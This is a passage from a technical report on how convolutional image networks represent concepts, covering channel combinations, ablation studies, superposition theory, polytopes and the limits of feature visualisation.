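In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) tested such combinations on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each concept in Broden, they trained one weight per channel while keeping the network fixed. To outline a concept, they added up the weights of the channels that exceeded their 0.5% thresholds at each position and marked the position if the sum was positive. They chose the best single channel on the same training images and compared it with the weighted combination on other images, again by overlap score.

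A combination of channels can match a concept better than a single channel does, even when one of the channels in it never responds to the concept. Suppose the images contain 100 pixels of dog and 100 pixels of cat, and a fur channel marks all 200. Its overlap with "dog" is 100/200 = 0.5. A second channel detects cats' faces and marks 60 of the cat pixels and none of the dog pixels. With a weight of 1 for fur and −2 for cats' faces, the sum is positive on all the dog pixels but on only 40 of the cat pixels, so the overlap rises to 100/140 = 0.71.

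Fong and Vedaldi also ran a simpler test, classification, in which they used the combination only to predict whether an image contains the concept. They averaged each channel over the image for this test. The table shows the percentage of concepts for which the learned combination did at least as well as the best single channel.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
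| Outlining (682 concepts) | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Classification (1,189 concepts) | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

For some colours, the combination scored up to four times as high as the best channel. Where the combination did worse, the cause seems to be a lack of training data more than one channel capturing the concept completely. In the fifth layer, classification with a combination was worse for 133 concepts, 103 of which appeared in at most 20 training images. Very small objects also caused problems for outlining.

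To find out how many channels a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the channels with the largest weights and retrained those weights. In the fifth layer, outlining worked best with about 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification stopped improving at about 15 channels for scenes and by 50 for most other types. These numbers are rough. Adding more channels made the outlines of parts and materials worse, and Fong and Vedaldi attribute this to unstable training rather than to the channels themselves.

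These results are compatible with the rotation test. A combination of 8 or 16 channels out of 256 stays close to the original channels because it ignores most of them, whereas a random rotation mixes all 256. If the channels were not special, we would have no reason to expect so few to be enough. The channels that match a concept best on their own also tend to get the largest weights in the combination. For 82% of the concepts in the fifth layer, a channel's own overlap score was significantly correlated with its learned weight, counting negative weights as zero.

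The improvement from combining channels was also larger in networks trained without labels, on tasks such as tracking objects in video. In these networks, combinations scored five to six times as high as single channels, compared with two to four times as high across several designs trained on labelled images. Fong and Vedaldi take this as a sign that networks trained without labels spread the concepts over more channels.

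The weights also give each concept a direction, so we can compare concepts by the angle between their directions. For outlining, the closest concepts to "dog" were "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 would mean the same direction), and "horse", with 0.73. For classification, the closest was "muzzle". We can also add and subtract directions. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" comes closest to "sky", but the match is weak, with a similarity of only 0.17.

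A learned combination shows that the layer contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it, because the combination's weights belong to a separate model that Fong and Vedaldi trained.

### Channels that serve several concepts

Fong and Vedaldi also examined how many concepts one channel helps to represent, by counting how often each channel was the best single channel for a concept. In the first layer, about 15% of the channels were best for at least 20 concepts in the outlining test, and about as many were best for at least 30 in the classification test. The averages were 10.7 and 18.6 concepts per channel, because there were many more concepts than channels. In most cases, many channels were never chosen.

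Some sharing is therefore unavoidable in such a count, and it doesn't necessarily mean that a channel is polysemantic. Channel 66 in the fifth layer, for example, scores well for sheep, horses and cows. It seems to detect the torsos of grazing animals, a single concept that Broden has no label for.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, tried to separate such cases from real polysemanticity. Their method extends Network Dissection by describing a unit with a logical formula instead of a single label. It starts with the labels that best match the unit, adds another concept to each with "and", "or" or "and not", and keeps the ten formulas with the highest overlap. It repeats the last two steps until the formulas reach the limit of ten concepts.

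They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. Network Dissection labels one of these units "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. The best formula with ten concepts includes volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excludes football fields, with an overlap of 0.17. The unit apparently detects sports grounds in general. Another formula, "cradle or autobus or fire escape", combines three seemingly unrelated things that all have vertical rails.

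Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% detected a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated ones. This is one of the few estimates of how common polysemantic units are, but it depends on the researchers' judgement. A unit that seems polysemantic may respond to a common property that nobody noticed, as with the rails. On the other hand, the formulas miss much of what the units do. Longer formulas raised the average overlap only from 0.059 to 0.099, and the method uses only each unit's strongest responses, so it would miss weaker responses to other things.

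### Removing one unit at a time

All of these methods compare a unit's activity with labels. Ablation instead tests what the network does without the unit, usually by setting all the values in its feature map to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used this to find out whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured the class selectivity of a unit as

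selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average activity for all other classes. The result is 1 if the unit responds to only one class and 0 if it responds equally to all.

Selective units were no more important than others. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, removing more selective units tended to increase the loss less (rank correlation −0.43). Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units were also no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods for interpreting networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

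They also found that networks which generalise well depend less on any particular unit. They trained 200 networks with the same design on CIFAR-10 and removed more and more units from each. The five networks that did best on new images were less affected than the five that did worst. Networks that had to memorise random labels were also more sensitive to the loss of units than networks trained on correct labels.

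Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy hides large losses in individual classes. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, they removed a conv5 unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. A drop of 50 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.14 points.

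More than half of the units in conv5 caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when removed. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because with only 200 test images per class, some of the largest drops will be partly due to chance. But the same exaggeration applies to removing random directions, which Zhou and colleagues also tried, and that did less damage to individual classes than removing units. This is further evidence that the channels are special, and unlike the rotation test, it doesn't depend on labelled concepts.

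But a class rarely depended on one unit alone. When Zhou and colleagues removed the units most important to a class one after another, its accuracy fell by an average of 28 points after five units and by more than 40 after ten. Removing randomly chosen units had almost no effect. A class therefore depends heavily on a small group of units, much as Net2Vec needs a small group of channels to outline an object. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that removing whole groups of filters from VGG-19 harmed some classes more than others, and even improved accuracy on some.

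### Training against selective units

Ablation has two weaknesses as a test of importance. If several units do the same job, removing one of them has little effect, even though the job may be essential. And removing a unit from a finished network doesn't show whether the network could have learned to work without such units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training instead, using the loss

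loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

With a negative α, selective units increase the loss, so training makes units less selective. With a positive α, it makes them more selective.

In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced the average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Reducing it by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. Making units more selective lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

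Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations of channels, in case the networks had kept selective directions and only rotated them away from the channels, as in the test by Bau and colleagues. These combinations had become less selective too, so the networks had apparently learned a code in which no single direction stands for one class.

This is consistent with the finding that removing a bed unit harms bedroom recognition, because a network may depend on the selective units it has learned even though another network can do the same task without them. But *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that the class selectivity of single units may be a "red herring" for understanding how networks work.

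However, a unit can be selective for a feature without being highly selective for any one class. A perfect fur detector in a CIFAR-10 network would have, say, an average activity of 1 for cats, dogs, deer and horses and 0 for the other six categories. Then μ_max is 1 and μ_rest is 3/9, which gives a selectivity of only 0.5. Morcos and colleagues point out that they did not measure selectivity for features, so their results may not apply to it. The experiments show that networks can do without units for whole classes, but they provide much less evidence about units for curves, fur or wheels.

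### What counts as an object detector

In 2015 Bolei Zhou and colleagues called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most had the same object in the highlighted patches. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argue that this standard is much too low. They recorded the responses of AlexNet units to 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classifies correctly, about 720 per class. Even if all 60 top images belong to one class, they are only 8% of it, and the unit might hardly respond to the rest.

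Class selectivity can also be misleading because a unit can score high even when most of the photographs it responds to are from other classes. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for 10% of lighthouse photographs and 1% of all others, and 0 otherwise. Its average activity is 0.1 for lighthouses and 0.01 for the rest, so its selectivity is 0.09/0.11 = 0.82, which seems high. But it responds to 72 lighthouses and about 7,200 other photographs.

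Gale and colleagues therefore recommend measures from signal detection. The hit rate is the share of a class's images that activate the unit above a threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of all other images that do so. At the best threshold, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a useless one. The lighthouse unit scores 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09.

By these measures, even the most selective units in AlexNet had a low hit rate, a high false alarm rate or both. The same was true of units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) that earlier work using Network Dissection had identified as object detectors. Gale and colleagues conclude that the hidden layers of such networks don't learn object detectors.

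Whether this follows depends on what we want a detector to do. No unit in their tests could replace the output layer's unit for a class, but a unit could meet the overlap threshold of 0.04 without being able to do that. Their tests also use ImageNet's class labels, which are often narrower than the concepts in Broden. A unit that detected every dog's face perfectly would still produce many false alarms for any one breed. The results are therefore stronger evidence against units that each represent a whole class than against units that detect parts or broader categories.

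Jeffrey Bowers, one of Gale's co-authors, had earlier found units that responded to only one letter or word in a different kind of network, the recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step. These units appeared when a network had to remember several words at once but not when it learned words one at a time. Bowers and colleagues argued that they prevent the ambiguous blends that arise when overlapping distributed patterns for several words are active together. Such units may be less useful in a classifier that has to name only one object per photograph.

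### Concepts with more than one direction

Since 2018, many researchers have looked for concepts in directions instead of single channels. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than 30 such methods, traces the change to two methods from 2018, Net2Vec and Been Kim and colleagues' TCAV. TCAV trains a linear classifier on all the values of a layer to separate examples of a concept from other images, and takes the classifier's weights as the concept's direction. Net2Vec uses the channels at one position at a time, so it can also show where in the image the concept is.

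Both methods assume that one direction is enough for each concept. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) argue in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* that this is often too simple. They train a separate direction for every image to distinguish the concept from the background in that image alone. A concept such as "car" is then represented by many directions, one for each image.

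In six networks, including vision transformers, they found that these clouds often consist of several groups. For example, a network may represent nearby cars differently from distant ones. The clouds for different concepts can also overlap, as those for cars, buses and trucks do in one of the transformers. A direction trained on all the images averages over the groups and can miss the smaller ones, even when there are only 50 to 100 images.

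A direction trained on a single image also depends on that image's background, so some of the groups may reflect the setting rather than the object. But if the groups do reflect the object, the number of channels that Net2Vec needs for a concept is an average over several patterns, and the network may represent a distant car with different channels from a nearby one.

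## Why training spreads concepts over channels

In a trained convolutional network, a concept usually corresponds to a small group of channels, many of which also respond to other concepts. The loss function doesn't require this arrangement. It may arise partly because a convolutional layer represents what is at each position with only a limited set of numbers.

### What the grid leaves to the channels

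Feature maps shift when an object moves, so the position of a response on a convolutional layer's grid indicates where the object is. Only the channel values at that position can indicate what it is, for example an ear rather than a wheel.

Because of weight sharing, every position uses the same channels. The third convolution of the small CIFAR-10 classifier outputs 8 × 8 × 128 = 8,192 numbers, but they come from only 128 filters. A locally connected layer of the same size would have 8,192 filters, so one channel could detect clouds near the top of the image and wheels near the bottom. A channel in a convolutional layer can't detect different things at different positions, except to the extent that padding reveals position, so the same 128 channels must represent everything the layer needs to detect anywhere in the image.

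Larger networks often have a few hundred channels per layer. AlexNet's conv5 has 256, and the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 has 512. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, not counting their parts, textures and colours, so these layers have too few channels for a local code with one channel per concept. Training also encourages concepts to share channels, because the gradient of each filter weight sums over every position and every class.

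This argument is based on the architecture, not experiments, and it isn't conclusive. Convolution also saves channels, because one channel can detect the same edge anywhere in the image. A layer doesn't have to represent a whole object at one position, because a later filter can recognise a dog from an ear at one position and a snout at another.

Distributed codes do not require convolution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, recounts Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 demonstration that networks can learn such codes. His networks had no convolutional layers. Convolution may add to the pressure to share channels, but there must also be more general causes.

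### Features at right angles, but not along the channels

A unit can be polysemantic even if the layer has enough channels for all its features. Let f₁ be 1 if there is fur at some position and 0 if not, and let f₂ be the same for wheels. Suppose two channels have the following values before ReLU:

c₁ = f₁ + f₂

c₂ = f₁ − f₂

The direction for fur is (1, 1) and the direction for wheels is (1, −1). The first channel responds to both, so it looks polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. As with the rotated lamp and bed channels, weighted sums of the two values recover both features exactly, so the units look mixed only because of the choice of axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory and experiments, therefore distinguishes such rotated codes from superposition, in which the feature directions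 overlap.

In a network made only of weighted sums, training would not favor separate channels over a rotated code. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain that functions such as ReLU change this because they act on each channel separately. The researchers call the channel axes of a layer with such a function a privileged basis.

| Present | c₁, c₂ | After ReLU |
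|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Fur | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Wheels | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Both | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

After ReLU, no weighted sum of the two channels gives the value of f₁. Any weighted sum that is 0 for wheels alone, (1, 0), is also 0 for (2, 0), where fur is present. If each feature has its own channel, the values are never negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the next layer can use them directly. This favors aligning features with channels during training. It is consistent with Network Dissection's rotation test, in which random mixtures of channels matched far fewer concepts than the channels themselves.

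The incentive isn't a guarantee, as Elhage and colleagues also emphasise. For example, with a bias of 1, the second channel becomes f₁ − f₂ + 1, which is never negative, so the rotated code passes through ReLU unchanged.

### More features than channels

A layer with 256 channels has room for at most 256 directions at right angles to each other. If it represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for representing more features than there are dimensions. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition that requires the directions to overlap and a single decoder to be able to recover every feature to within a chosen error.

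In the smallest example, which Shi and colleagues work out in full, one number represents two features:

h = f₁ − f₂

Fur makes h positive and wheels make it negative. Two units in the next layer can separate them, one computing ReLU(h) and the other ReLU(−h). Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. For p = 0.1 this gives:

| Present | h | ReLU(h), estimate of fur | ReLU(−h), estimate of wheels | Frequency |
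|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 81% |
| Fur | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9% |
| Wheels | −1 | 0 | 1 | 9% |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

Errors occur only when both features are present, because they cancel out. The probability of this is p², so it falls much faster than p as the features become rarer. The same holds for graded features that are zero or positive, except that they cancel only partly if their values differ.

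The ReLUs are essential. If the next layer could use only a weighted sum, its best estimate of f₁ would be p + h/2. For p = 0.01, this gives 0.51 when only fur is present and −0.49 when only wheels are. Fur and wheels contribute equally to the variation in h, and a weighted sum can't separate them, so the best linear estimate explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare they are. The ReLU estimates explain a share of 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 89% for p = 0.1 and 99% for p = 0.01.

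### Rarity and importance

Sharing a dimension is worthwhile if it causes less error than leaving a feature out. If h represented only fur and the network always treated wheels as absent, the squared error would be 1 whenever there were wheels, or p on average. If the two features share h, both estimates are wrong whenever fur and wheels occur together, so the average error is 2p². This is smaller than p whenever p is below one half. For p = 0.1, sharing reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.02.

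Importance changes this threshold. Suppose an error about fur counts fully and an error about wheels counts with a weight of I, which is less than 1. Dropping wheels now costs Ip and sharing costs (1 + I)p², so sharing is better only if

p < I/(1 + I)

If wheels matter a tenth as much as fur, sharing a channel between them is better only if each feature is present less than 9% of the time. Otherwise, it is better to keep fur free of interference.

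Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see whether they would learn such solutions. Each network compresses a list of features f into a shorter list h = Wf, then approximates f as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of W is the direction of one feature. One experiment used five features of different importance and only two dimensions for h. The arrangement of directions the network learned depended on how often the features were zero.

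| Features | Arrangement in two dimensions |
|---|---|
| Dense (rarely zero) | The two most important features at right angles, the other three left out |
| Zero 80% of the time | The four most important features in two opposite pairs, the fifth left out |
| Zero 90% of the time | All five features, pointing to the corners of a pentagon |

The opposite pairs use the code h = f₁ − f₂ once in each dimension. The pentagon also needs the bias b. If all five directions have length 1, and one feature has a value of 1 and the rest are 0, the weighted sums for the five outputs are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. ReLU removes the two negative values. A bias of −0.31 also removes the two small positive values, but it reduces the correct output from 1 to 0.69. Training has to balance this reduction against the interference.

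The details depend on the model. According to Shi and colleagues, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a related model in 2022 that uses squares instead of ReLU. In that model, the most important features each get their own dimension, the least important are dropped, and those in between can share dimensions. For features with a mean of zero, sharing is optimal only if the average of f⁴ is more than three times the square of the average of f², where f is the feature's value. If a feature is 1 or −1 with probability p/2 each, and otherwise 0, the ratio of these two quantities is p/p² = 1/p, so the feature must be present less than a third of the time.

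How often features appear together also affects which directions they get. Fur and wheels rarely appear in the same small patch of a photograph, so giving them opposite directions would cause few errors. Features that often appear together may need separate directions, or the network may give them similar ones so that each helps to reconstruct the other.

### Width and the number of active features

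With only two dimensions, five features must overlap strongly. In a wider layer, each pair can be close to a right angle. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the average squared cosine between two different directions is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

This is 0.375 for five features in two dimensions, which corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.61. For 1,000 features in 256 channels, it can be as low as 0.0029, or a typical cosine of 0.05. An active feature then interferes very little with any other.

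The interference adds up when many features are active. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by representing red, green and blue as directions 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. A dark red with one third of full red and no green or blue has the values (1/3, 0). A salmon colour with full red and two thirds each of green and blue has the same values, because the green and blue cancel most of the red. No decoder can tell the two colours apart. If at most two of the three features can be active at once, each pair of values corresponds to only one colour.

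Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove limits on how many on/off features can be active at once before a decoder with ReLU fails to identify them. With m channels and n features, the limit is on the order of √m if the decoder must work for every combination of active features, even when the feature directions are spread out as evenly as possible. If the active features are random and the decoder may occasionally fail, the limit is on the order of m/log n. For 256 channels and 1,000 features, √m is 16 and m/log n is about 37, but the actual limits may differ because these expressions omit constant factors.

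A convolutional network may have an advantage here, because each position in an early layer depends on a small patch of the image, which contains only a few of the things that could appear in a photograph. In later layers, each position covers a larger part of the image, so more features may be active there at once. This argument, too, is based on the architecture rather than on measurements.

### How the loss function affects sharing

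Whether training finds a shared code also depends on how it measures error. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 ReLU units to apply ReLU to each of 100 rarely active features. With squared error, the network handled half of the features and ignored the rest.

When trained on the fourth power of the error instead, the network spread the errors almost evenly over all 100 features. Five to seven units represented each feature, and each unit helped represent 10 to 12 features. This is a distributed code in the sense of Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart.

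A loss based on the fourth power of the error penalises one large error more than several small ones. An error of 1 on one feature gives the same total squared error as an error of 0.5 on each of four features, but the fourth powers add up to 1 in the first case and only 0.25 in the second. Image classifiers use another kind of loss, based on the class scores, so these results don't predict how much sharing to expect in them.

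### Sharing by chance

In all these examples of superposition, units are polysemantic because there are too many features for each to have its own channel. Shi and colleagues also report work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on incidental polysemanticity, which arises even when there are enough channels. Because the weights start out random, one channel may happen to be the best match for two unrelated features. Training then strengthens both connections. Noise, or a penalty that favours few active units, can preserve this overlap. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated this in simplified models and observed it in trained ones.

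Such coincidences are common even when there are many more channels than features. If 20 features were each assigned at random to one of 100 channels, we would expect 20 × 19/(2 × 100) = 1.9 pairs of features to share a channel. If one feature of a pair raises the channel's value and the other lowers it, as with h = f₁ − f₂, sharing causes few errors as long as the two rarely occur together. Training then does little to separate them, because separating them would barely reduce the loss.

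Widening a layer should therefore reduce this kind of sharing but may not eliminate it. Finding a polysemantic unit also doesn't show that the layer has run out of channels.

### What would count as evidence in a trained network

Rotation, superposition and chance can all produce a unit that responds to both fur and wheels. Shi and colleagues mention redundancy as another possible cause, because noise during training makes it safer to spread a feature over several units. This would fit Morcos and colleagues' finding that networks which generalise well depend less on any particular unit. But no study has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemantic units in a trained network. Barez and colleagues describe superposition as a hypothesis rather than an established fact even in large language models, where researchers have studied it most.

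In a toy model, researchers choose the features and can inspect their directions. In a trained network they know neither, and the answer can depend on what they count as a feature. The two-unit code for animals at the start of this report shows the problem. Ducks have the pattern (1, 1), hens (1, 0) and otters (0, 1). If we count the three animals as features, their directions overlap, and if only one animal appears at a time, later units can recover all three:

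duck = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1)

hen = ReLU(u₁ − u₂)

otter = ReLU(u₂ − u₁)

This is superposition by Shi and colleagues' definition. But if we count "bird" and "lives in or on water" as the features, each has its own unit and there is no superposition. So to show that a layer holds more features than dimensions, researchers need to specify a list of features, an acceptable error and the kind of decoder, then show that the decoder can recover more of the listed features than the layer has dimensions. Shi and colleagues leave this to future work.

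Earlier results on convolutional networks don't meet this standard. Net2Vec learned directions for 682 concepts in a layer with 256 channels, so those directions must overlap. But "dog" and "cat" may have similar directions because both animals have fur, and the learned combinations of channels outlined many concepts only roughly. Gorton found that combinations of channels in InceptionV1 encode some missing curve orientations, which shows that features need not lie along the channels but not that there are more features than channels.

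Shi and colleagues cite a few more recent studies of convolutional networks, which also provide indirect evidence. Kong and colleagues (2026) split units into several units with fewer connections each, without increasing the number of non-zero weights. This made units less polysemantic and improved accuracy on artificial logic tasks, and it also improved accuracy in convolutional networks. They attribute the gains to fewer collisions between features, but splitting the units at random worked almost as well, so their explanation needs further testing.

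Fel and colleagues (2026) found that, in InceptionV1 and two more recent networks, small groups of directions described concepts better than single directions did. If a concept such as the angle of a curve needs a plane rather than a line, counting one direction per feature gives the wrong number of features. This makes the usual test for superposition less reliable, but it doesn't rule out superposition, because planes can overlap too.

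### Superposition and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes networks easier to fool this way, because an attacker can exploit many small overlaps at once.

For example, suppose a unit detects wheels with a bias of −0.2, and the directions of 100 other features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the direction for wheels. If one of these features is fully active, it contributes 0.1, too little to overcome the bias. An attacker can instead raise all 100 features by 0.03 each. Together they contribute 100 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the unit outputs 0.1 although there are no wheels. This changes the vector of feature values by a length of only √100 × 0.03 = 0.3, compared with 1 for fully activating one feature. Ordinary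 images rarely contain such a combination, so training rarely penalizes the error.

In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to small changes of this kind rose more than threefold as superposition formed. According to Shi and colleagues, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more thoroughly. Their simplest network computes h = Ex from the input x and gives each class i a score, the dot product of wᵢ and h. The change that most increases the score of class a relative to class b, for a given length, points along

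Eᵀ(wₐ − w_b)

When the directions for different classes overlap, the predicted attack also changes input features that belong to neither class. Attacks found by gradient descent pointed in nearly the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Attacks transferred better between networks whose class directions overlapped in similar ways. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the learned directions were at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

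These results show that superposition can cause adversarial vulnerability in simple networks. The evidence from larger networks is weaker, and little of it concerns convolution. Stevinson and colleagues found that as they narrowed one layer of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the pattern of successful attacks became more closely related to the overlaps between class directions. This is a correlation, and it concerns the directions of the final classes rather than features inside the network.

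Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied a convolutional network, ResNet-18. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's channel values as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The autoencoder reconstructed the values more accurately for ResNets that were more robust to attacks, using the same number of active directions. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, and argue that superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial examples. But the values could be easier to reconstruct for other reasons, which they did not rule out.

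Bereska and colleagues (2025) also used sparse autoencoders but estimated the number of features from how evenly activity was spread over the learned directions. By this measure, training against attacks sometimes increased the number of features while making the network more robust. They suggest the effect depends on how difficult the task is relative to the network's size. The two studies measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they leave open whether reducing superposition would make an ordinary image classifier more robust.

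### Regions instead of directions

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) question whether directions are the right way to describe features. They start from a unit in a late layer of InceptionV1 that responds to dogs' noses and metal poles. They argue that neither units nor directions have a fixed meaning, because a direction's effect on later layers depends on which ReLUs are active.

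In a network with ReLU, the meaning of a layer's values can depend on their size as well as their direction, so doubling them all can change the features instead of only making them stronger. For example, if two later units compute ReLU(h) and ReLU(2h − 3), their outputs are (1, 0) for h = 1 and (2, 1) for h = 2. Doubling h switches on the second unit and changes the direction of the output. When Black and colleagues increased the values in a hidden layer of an image classifier for a picture of a cougar, the network labelled it a cheetah.

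An alternative is to divide the space of channel values into regions. Each later ReLU unit is on at one side of a boundary and off at the other. Together, these boundaries cut the space into flat-sided pieces called polytopes. Within one polytope, the same units are on, so the later layers compute a single weighted sum plus a constant. A direction can have a stable meaning within one polytope but may mean something different in another.

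Black and colleagues predicted that a polysemantic direction would pass through several regions, each with one meaning, and that boundaries would be denser between different kinds of image than within one kind. They report that experiments on convolutional image classifiers and language models supported both predictions.

The polytope account and superposition are partly compatible. In the code h = f₁ − f₂, the two ReLUs have their boundary at h = 0, with fur on one side and wheels on the other, so a single polysemantic channel has two regions with one meaning each. Elhage and colleagues also rely on ReLU to remove interference. The accounts differ in their basic unit of description. Superposition uses directions, which are easier to work with but ignore part of what ReLU does. The polytope account uses polytopes, which describe a ReLU network exactly, but their number grows exponentially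 with the number of units. In the InceptionV1 layer with the dog-nose unit, they divide a space of 832 × 7 × 7 = 40,768 dimensions, so researchers have to group many polytopes together before they can interpret any of them.

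## Why people find these representations hard to read

People can view only the first layer's filters directly as images. To find out what a later unit or a combination of units represents, they look at images that activate it, either photographs from a dataset or synthetic images optimised to activate it. Both kinds of image can give a wrong impression of what it represents.

### What the top-ranked photographs leave out

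The photographs that activate a unit most strongly are only a small part of those that activate it. For example, if a unit is active on a tenth of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, the top nine are drawn from 5,000, and all come from the extreme end of the unit's range.

Images that weakly activate a learned direction can look quite different from those that strongly activate it. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated images that activate one direction in a convolutional network from the DINOv3 family to different degrees. At low activation, the images showed green surfaces with line markings, like a tennis court, usually without a ball. At high activation, they showed a tennis ball, often in other surroundings. A person who saw only the strongest examples would call the direction a ball detector and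 miss its response to courts.

One remedy is to sample each feature's whole range of values. Gorton divided the range between zero and the highest value into ten equal intervals and drew random photographs from each. This takes longer, and weak responses are harder to interpret, as Cammarata found with the curve detectors.

### How synthetic images mislead

Feature visualisation, which Cammarata and colleagues used on the curve detectors, looks for the image x with the highest value of

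s(x) − λR(x)

where s(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural (for instance, for large differences between neighbouring pixels) and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the result is often meaningless fine-grained noise. Offert (2017), in *I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, argues that the penalty builds human expectations into the picture. If the image is smooth, for example, we can't tell whether the unit prefers smooth shapes or the penalty produced them.

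Even with a well-chosen penalty, the highest-scoring image may not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nearly every real sequence has about 600 heads. Zhou and colleagues argue that the image with the highest score can similarly be unlike any photograph that activates the unit.

The image can even have nothing to do with what the unit normally detects. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Robert Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that feature visualisation produced unrelated pictures, while the networks still processed photographs as before. To see how this is possible, let n(x) be 0 for photographs and 1 for images that look synthetic, and suppose a unit computes

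output = (1 − n(x)) × wheel(x) + n(x) × flower(x)

This unit detects wheels in photographs. But the optimisation starts from noise, where n(x) is 1, so it moves towards flowers and can stay among synthetic-looking images to the end. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a neat switch, but the example shows that researchers can't establish from a synthetic image what a unit does with photographs, so they also have to test it on photographs.

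Zhou and colleagues try to keep the synthetic images closer to photographs. Instead of searching for one best image, they draw images with a probability proportional to

p(x) × exp(βs(x))

where p(x) is the probability of the image among natural photographs and β sets how strongly the feature counts. They approximate this with a diffusion model and adjust each of its steps to increase s(x). Four people compared the results with images from ordinary optimisation without knowing which method had produced them. They rated how clearly each set of four images showed a common concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. All four people rated the new method higher on average, but by very different margins. One gave the two methods average scores of 2.90 and 2.77, and another gave 3.57 and 1.02.

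The new images still depend on the diffusion model's training data. When Zhou and colleagues used a model trained only on faces, the measured image quality dropped. So the problem Offert describes remains, although photographs are a better source of expectations than a hand-written penalty.

### Can people predict a unit's response?

A person who looks at nine images and thinks of a word for them may still be wrong about what the unit responds to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore tested whether such images help people predict what a unit will do (*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, 2020). They showed participants reference images that activate a unit of InceptionV1 very strongly or very weakly. Participants then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more, so guessing would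 be correct 50% of the time.

With synthetic reference images, participants chose correctly 82% of the time. With photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline, they reached 92% and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. With just one reference image, accuracy was 65% for a synthetic image and 73% for a photograph. Without reference images, participants were close to chance. The two experiments had only 10 and 23 participants, but participants did better with photographs in both. Those with experience of convolutional networks did no better than those without. Units that other researchers had picked out as especially easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

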